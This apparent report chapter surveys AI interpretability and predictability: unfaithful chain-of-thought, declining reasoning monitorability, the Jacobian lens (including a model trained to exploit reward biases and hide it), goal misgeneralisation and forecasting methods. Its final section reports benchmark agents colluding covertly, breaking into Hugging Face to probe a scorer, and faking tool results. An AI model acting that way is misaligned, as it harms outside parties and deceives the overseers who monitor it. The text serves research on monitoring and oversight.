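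*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' readable text matches their computation by separately asking them questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes systematically answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. A model that had simply compared the two sizes would not keep contradicting itself, so something about the question probably favoured "yes", and the argument then supported that answer. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding, but its features showed a different method.

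Jose tested the third property, whether the answer depends on the text, by removing the illegible parts of a chain of thought and letting the model answer from the rest. Accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the illegible text helped the model answer. But deleting passages also leaves gaps that make the text unlike what the model normally reads, and that alone could cause mistakes. Deleting legible passages of the same length would be a useful control.

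When Jose sampled many attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were not clearly better or worse than the others. This is compatible with the deletion result, because an attempt may depend on its notes even if clearer notes would have worked as well. Jose concludes that the illegible text probably carries meaning but may be no more effective than plain language. If so, there may be little reason to accept unreadable reasoning for the sake of better answers.

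### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has found that its recent models' reasoning is becoming less monitorable, meaning that their chains of thought reveal less about misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease is "substantial" and holds at most output lengths.

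Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's earlier paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of this ability as reassuring. The company says that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that told the model to do so, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It has also seen no sign of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The main loss therefore seems to be in what the chain of thought covers, since it may omit things people need to know even when they can understand every sentence.

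OpenAI had hoped to prevent this by rewarding the results of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explains that a model trained this way has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought. But unsupervised text can also drift away from plain English. DeepSeek did supervise the language of R1's reasoning, and its safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. R1's reasoning may therefore look harmless partly because training rewarded it for looking harmless. Korbak cites work suggesting that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning makes the monitor less useful.

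Pachocki gives three reasons why monitorability is falling. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they have become much more capable without writing any reasoning, which weakens Korbak's argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text. Pachocki doesn't say how much each cause contributes, and they call for different remedies. Separating reasoning from communication, for example, would not expose steps that a model never needs to write.

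Astra's design adds another way to compute without words. According to Jeremy Kahn's article in *Fortune* (2026), part of the network is a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. The Sokoban agent similarly updates its memory three times before each action. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried more about other companies taking the method further than about Astra itself.

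### Turning activations into words

If more of the reasoning happens inside the layers, researchers can try to translate the activations instead. The logit lens, which revealed the chess moves that Leela's middle layers favoured, also works on language models, where it scores words. It decodes every layer as if it represented information in the same way as the last one, so its results are often meaningless in earlier layers. In a variant called the tuned lens, researchers train a translation for each layer to match the model's final output, but it tends to show the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

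Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model could put into words, even if it isn't about to do so. They measured how a small change to the activations **h** in layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the current token *t* and at later tokens *t*′. They then averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

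*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂**h**<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the translation. Averaging over many texts matters because the same activations can have an unusual effect in one text. In a question about legs, activations for "spider" may make "8" more likely, but over many unrelated texts their most consistent effect should be to make "spider" more likely.

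The researchers gave Claude models the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers. When a model silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

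A sensible-looking word could still be a coincidence, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the translations by swapping directions. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, the swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so it is unlikely that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained part of the direction for "8".

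They then tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. They used separate methods to find a direction for each concept, then split it into a combination of a few of the lens's word directions and whatever was left over.

| What they swapped | Changed the item the model named | Changed the answer to a question with an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
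| The part made of word directions | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's own word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap counted as a success in the first column if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the second if the new answer was the most likely output. The part of the concept direction made of word directions produced most of the effect, although it usually accounted for less than a sixth of the concept direction's variance.

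Researchers can also test a lens on a model whose hidden behavior they already know. One such model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, but showed neither in a model without this training. The logit lens missed both words. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor usually wouldn't. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, so outsiders can examine it too.

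### What has no human word

The Jacobian lens shows only what a model could put into words, and much of a model's computation needs no words. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage with a question, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state while it read the question. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, the same swap had no such effect, and the model continued in fluent Spanish. In another test, a model broke lines of text at the right width, but the lens showed a number for the width only when the question required one. A model may therefore be using information that the lens doesn't show.

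A translation can also be misleading when a concept has no name. The lens ranks the words in its vocabulary for any activations it receives, so it will give the nearest words even if none of them fits. AlphaZero's idea of provoking a pawn move to prepare a queen sacrifice might come out as "attack" or "weakness". Both words are relevant, but a player couldn't learn from them when to use the idea, and they would make it look more human than it is.

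The swaps don't rule this out, because Gurnee and colleagues chose questions whose unspoken step had a name, such as "spider" or "China". Word directions may carry most of the reasoning in those questions and much less in others. Small numbers have names too, but swapping them often failed. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with these numbers outside the word directions, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the words.

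The basic lens is also limited to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases, which should help with concepts that people can describe but not name in one word. For a concept that nobody can describe, researchers could add a new word to the vocabulary, as Hewitt and colleagues proposed, but they would first have to find the concept. A good place to look would be activations that change the model's answer even with the most closely related word directions held fixed. In the spider-type questions, the remainder of a concept's direction changed only 6% of answers with that concept's word directions held fixed. That share might be much larger in a field where a model knows more than people do.

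The same approach might help with "vantage". OpenAI could apply the lens wherever the word appears in a chain of thought. If the lens returned the same few ordinary words each time, "vantage" would probably be shorthand for them. If the only consistent result was "vantage" itself, the word could be residue or have a private meaning, and researchers would have to delete it and see whether the answer changed.

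## How far an agent's behaviour can be predicted

Probes, features and chains of thought describe what an agent has computed, but whether they help predict what it will do depends on what is being predicted. This could be how a game will end, whether the agent will succeed at a particular task, which action it will take next, or how it will behave in a setting unlike its training. The same agent can be easy to predict in one of these respects and very hard to predict in another.

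### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used chess to show that people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing the actions that lead to it, as spectators can when AlphaZero plays a club player. The standard rating formula turns their confidence into a number. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

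A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game. A draw counts as half a point, so over 100 games this could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

The wording of a forecast is therefore important. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, which gave it 64 points out of 100. Under the formula, that score corresponds to a lead of only 100 rating points. Predicting before each game that AlphaZero would not lose would have been right all 100 times, while predicting that it would win would have been right 28 times.

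In chess, little except the result matters, so it does no harm if nobody can foresee the moves. But an agent that manages a company's computers might complete a task in a way its owners would never have allowed. Even if they can reliably predict that it will succeed, they can't tell from that prediction whether it will use such a method.

### Why long sequences are hard to predict

People can sometimes predict an agent's individual actions fairly well. Leela Chess Zero chose the same move as a human player in up to 46% of positions, so a person who expected it to play the human move would have been right almost half the time at best.

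Errors add up over a sequence. If a forecaster predicts each step with accuracy *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p<sup>n</sup>*. With 95% accuracy over 50 steps, this is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. To have an even chance of predicting all 50 steps, the forecaster would need about 98.6% accuracy at each step.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a forecaster predicts every move correctly in 95 games out of 100 and gets every move wrong in the other five. If the games are equally long, it predicts 95% of moves correctly and also 95% of whole games. One error can also cause others, because the forecaster then bases its later predictions on the wrong position. It can avoid this by seeing each actual move before predicting the next, but then it predicts only one move ahead.

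If an agent draws its actions at random from its policy's probabilities, chance also limits how well they can be predicted. In one of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network gave two moves probabilities of 36.1% and 36.0%. If Leela drew its move at random from the network's probabilities, even a forecaster with a perfect copy of the network would be wrong nearly two times in three.

### What the impossibility arguments rule out

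The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are. For example, anyone who could predict all of AlphaZero's moves could play as well as it does. This is a good argument against perfect forecasts by an unaided person, but it doesn't rule out forecasts that are right most of the time, or forecasts by someone with a copy of the system.

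Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, seems to set a stricter limit. It implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a checker could tell whether any given program would ever output the word "attack", we could use it to find out whether any given program ever finishes. We would suppress the program's output, add an instruction to output "attack" when it finishes, and run the checker on the modified program. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes, so no such checker can exist.

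The theorem covers all programs, with no limit on their time or memory, so it doesn't imply that any particular agent is unpredictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents in mazes of 64 squares, where every episode ends after at most 200 steps. There are at most 2<sup>64</sup> arrangements of walls, so in principle someone could test them all, but a computer that tested a million a second would need more than half a million years. The time required is a serious obstacle to prediction, but it is a different problem from undecidability.

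Testing an agent on a random sample of levels takes much less computation than testing it on every level. If it completes all of 10,000 randomly generated levels, its true failure rate is probably below 0.03%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5%. This forecast is useful even though it can't guarantee the result on any one level, but it applies only to levels from the same generator.

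*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting where language models will succeed, defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster can achieve within a fixed limit on resources. The forecaster estimates the probability that a future output will be valid, given what has happened so far. By this definition, the same agent can be more predictable to a forecaster with more resources.

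### Forecasting success on a task

Predictability alone is not very useful, since an agent that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends balancing predictability against how often the system's outputs are valid. One suitable measure is the system's accuracy on the remaining tasks as a forecaster rejects those that seem most likely to go wrong.

Suppose one model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will miss. Another answers only 70 correctly, but a forecaster can pick out 50 questions of which the model gets 48 right. If people can leave the other 50 questions to an expert, the second model is the better choice, because it will be right on 96% of the questions they give it, compared with about 80% for the first.

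People informally predict a chatbot's behaviour whenever they decide what to ask it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to judge how it will do on other questions. These judgements were regular enough for language-processing software to predict, but they didn't always match how the models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

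For example, if a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model is worth using only where it is right more than 90% of the time. If a strong model's answers to difficult questions lead people to trust it where it is right only 85% of the time, they lose half a point per question on average. If they trust a weaker model only where it is right 95% of the time, they gain half a point. GPT-4's trouble with counting letters could mislead people in this way, because someone who had seen it count 30 letters correctly would probably expect it to manage 29.

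Newer models could reduce this problem by failing less often. They could also make it worse by earning more trust than they deserve.

More recently, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced these impressions with ratings of what each question demands, using 18 general scales for abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. They used the ratings to forecast which questions a model would answer correctly. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, they reported better forecasts than those of systems that learn directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This makes sense, because a new task may require a familiar mix of abilities even if it looks unlike earlier ones. But if a question is hard for a model for some unusual reason that no scale reflects, the forecast will be too optimistic.

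### Predicting from goals and beliefs

Spectators who expect AlphaZero to win are using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They treat the program as if it had beliefs and desires, and ask what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature, and the design stance, in which we assume it will work as its designers intended. Anyone who knows chess can predict that a program whose queen is under attack will probably move or defend it, although nobody can predict the program's move by following its electrons.

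The intentional stance fails if the forecaster attributes the wrong goal or beliefs to the agent, or overestimates its competence. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones is a failure of competence, so a spectator who reasonably expected such a strong program to save its stones would be wrong.

It is easy to attribute the wrong goal to an agent, because many goals lead to the same behaviour in familiar settings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall, and the agent got a reward only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

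The agent's success rate alone can hide this, because an agent that ignored the coin would often run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from the reward hacking in the boat race, where circling the lagoon earned a high score. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent scored badly in the new levels.

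They also proposed a way to test whether the intentional stance suits an agent. They calculate how probable a record of the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing one of a list of possible goals, then compare this with the record's probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies that need not have any goal. In a simple grid, they tested an agent that went to where its goal used to be. The negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for more probable records, was 14.1 with goals and 30 without, so the agent clearly counted as goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the explanation without goals.

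This gives a precise meaning to the question of whether an agent "has a goal", but someone has to list the possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

### What would have predicted the CoinRun agent

A careful observer could have seen before the test that the agent's goal was uncertain, because reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all earned the same reward in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall to distinguish the last two goals. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

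Looking inside the network could easily have led to the wrong prediction. Besides choosing actions, the network estimates future reward. This estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from this estimate would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or return to it.

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues had already examined a different CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They found internal features for coins, walls, enemies and buzzsaws, and showed how these affected the agent's estimate of its future success. At one point, the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98%. A feature can influence this estimate without guiding the agent's movements, so the result doesn't show that such agents look for coins. Finding features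 for both coins and walls also doesn't show which of them the agent will follow when they are in different places.

Hilton and colleagues' analysis better predicted the effects of damaging the network. They edited its weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards, then tested it on 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels failed because of buzzsaws | Because of enemies moving left | Because of enemies moving right |
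|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. Failures from enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can change direction. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, more than the edited agent did when buzzsaws were visible. The edited agent must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. The explanation predicted which failures would increase but not by how much.

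Work by Hilton and colleagues also suggests that varied training makes agents easier to interpret. With 100 training levels, agents completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features they examined to be interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, these figures rose to about 99% and 84%. The ratings were subjective, and the team considers the idea highly unproven.

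However, varying the layout of the levels did not teach the agent to follow the coin, because the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, agents went on treating the top-right corner as the goal until training had spread the target over quite a large area. People can predict that varying the right thing will help, but they have to find out by experiment how much variety an agent needs.

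### Reading and moving a goal inside a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers tried to predict its choice in 5,000 mazes where it had to pick one, using three distances, such as how far away the cheese was. They were right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese".

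This forecast used no information from inside the network. It shows that the agent's choice between goals depended on its surroundings, so someone who assumed the agent had a single fixed goal would have missed much of the pattern.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 sets of activations in one layer of the network tracked the cheese. Each set is a 16 × 16 grid of values that roughly corresponds to the maze. When they replaced all 11 with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely action at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The 11 sets therefore carry mostly information about the cheese, but also some other information.

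The researchers could redirect the agent by raising one activation out of 32,768. The agent then often went towards the corresponding part of the maze, but it ignored some locations, especially those far from its usual route to the corner. Changing all 11 sets worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. As with the buzzsaws, the network must have contained mechanisms that the researchers had not found.

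### Forecasting goals from training history

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences without examining the agent. They trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, in mazes. Some learned to find one object, and others to find one and then another. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first.

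The agents chose quite consistently between unfamiliar pairs of objects, although nothing in their training rewarded this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted these scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties.

To predict the preferences from training, they assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object moves its value towards a fixed target, and features the network learns more easily get a larger share of the change. Suppose the target is 1.5, all values start at zero, and "cross" gets twice as large a share as "red" or "diamond". An agent trained on a red cross will value "red" at 0.5 and "cross" at 1.0. If it had trained on a red diamond first, "red" would already be worth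 0.75, so training on the red cross would add less value to "cross".

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The chance of choosing object *A* over object *B* depends on the difference in their values:

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

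If a cross and a diamond are both in a colour the agent has no preference about, the agent in the second row will choose the cross in 44% of episodes in which it reaches one of them. The agent in the third row will do so in 62%, although it trained on the same two objects. Brown and Young observed both effects in their agents. Early preferences persisted, and an agent that already valued red learned to value crosses much less strongly.

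Their full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. They tested it on agents with training histories they hadn't used to fit it. The error in the next table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what the agents did, where zero means a perfect prediction.

| Basis of the forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last object in training | 0.207 |
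| All objects, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| All objects in order | 0.153 |

Knowing the whole history helped a lot, but knowing the order added very little on average. The model also predicted agents with two stages of training reasonably well when fitted only to agents with one. Brown and Young report that it identified the preferred object 87.71% of the time, but they measured this on the same data they used to fit it.

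A 2026 research agenda called developmental cognitive interpretability would extend this method to language models. It hopes to predict goals, beliefs and other mental states from training, and depends on four assumptions:

1. An agent's behaviour in new settings has some structure and isn't arbitrary.
2. A few understandable variables, such as how much it values certain things, can capture that structure.
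3. Information about training is enough to predict how these variables change.
4. What researchers learn from similar agents carries over to new kinds of training and new situations.

The maze agents partly support all four. For language models, the persona selection model gives some support to the second, if a character can serve as the variables, but nobody has directly demonstrated the third or fourth.

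Research on colour and shape raises doubts about the third assumption even in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes part of such preferences to the way images encode colour, which a forecaster could take into account. But it also reports that the preference can change with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. AlphaZero's opening preferences also varied between training runs. If chance differences in training determine an agent's preferences, its training history may only allow a forecast of how agents trained that way behave on average. Brown and Young trained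 each of their agents with only one seed, so they couldn't measure this variation directly.

### Whether explanations improve forecasts

An explanation can seem convincing without helping anyone predict what an agent will do. Saliency maps are a common example in research on game-playing agents. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, and people then infer why the agent acted as it did. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, these maps often highlight a gap through the wall of bricks. Many people interpret this to mean that agents learn to aim the ball at such gaps.

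*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested this by reflecting the bricks from left to right. If the agent was attending to the tunnel because it was a tunnel, the highlighted area should have moved with it. But the highlighting around the tunnel was not symmetrical, even when the researchers also reflected the ball and paddle. The original map may have shown correctly which pixels mattered in that one image, but people's explanation of it did not predict the highlighting in the reflected image.

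*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reports a more favourable result, that saliency maps improved non-experts' ability to reason about agents. The two results are compatible, since a map may help people notice that an agent relies on something irrelevant without helping them predict what it will do when the scene changes.

The clearest way to test an explanation of an agent would be to see whether it helps people predict the agent's actions in new situations. One group would see the explanation, a second would see none, and a third would see a plausible explanation of a different agent, because any explanation may make people look at the game more carefully. Some situations should be ones where the explanation and the agent's usual habits point to different actions, since otherwise people could do well just by learning the habits. Researchers can run the same test with a language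 model as the forecaster, which would be much cheaper.

Hilton and colleagues' edits and the redirected maze agent meet part of this standard, because in both cases the researchers' account of the network implied a change in behaviour that they could check. Predicting what an unedited agent will do in a new environment is harder, because many features may change at once and no edit determines which one will matter.

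### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a system for installing software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

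METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' motives from these messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include their chains of thought. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents soon discovered how to generate the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended vulnerability. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. A forecaster who knew only that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to submit the flag and stop. To predict the attack using the intentional stance, the forecaster would also have needed to know about their false belief.

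People had good reason to expect that agents given impossible tasks might try to cheat, because agents had been exploiting faulty scoring systems for years. There was also a more specific warning sign during training, when, according to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards from May. But it was much harder to foresee that agents would break into another company, or that some would risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. One of the investigators titled a personal account of the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

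Once the attack was under way, individual agents became much easier to predict. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the message board during this period and had been on it for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Anyone who knew this could have predicted an agent's choice with over 90% accuracy, but only after hundreds of agents had created the situation. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an online copy of the report, pointed out one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

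The agents' motives are also uncertain. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. A chain of thought may leave out or misstate what led to an action. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked tool results, although the cases METR found were small tests.

If METR is right about the motive, it should also be able to predict what the agents would do under different conditions. For example, agents that knew the scorer checked only the flag should submit it and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not test this on the main model involved because it had no access to that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

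The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Without that information, a forecaster can't tell whether the next model is likely to have learned the same behaviour.
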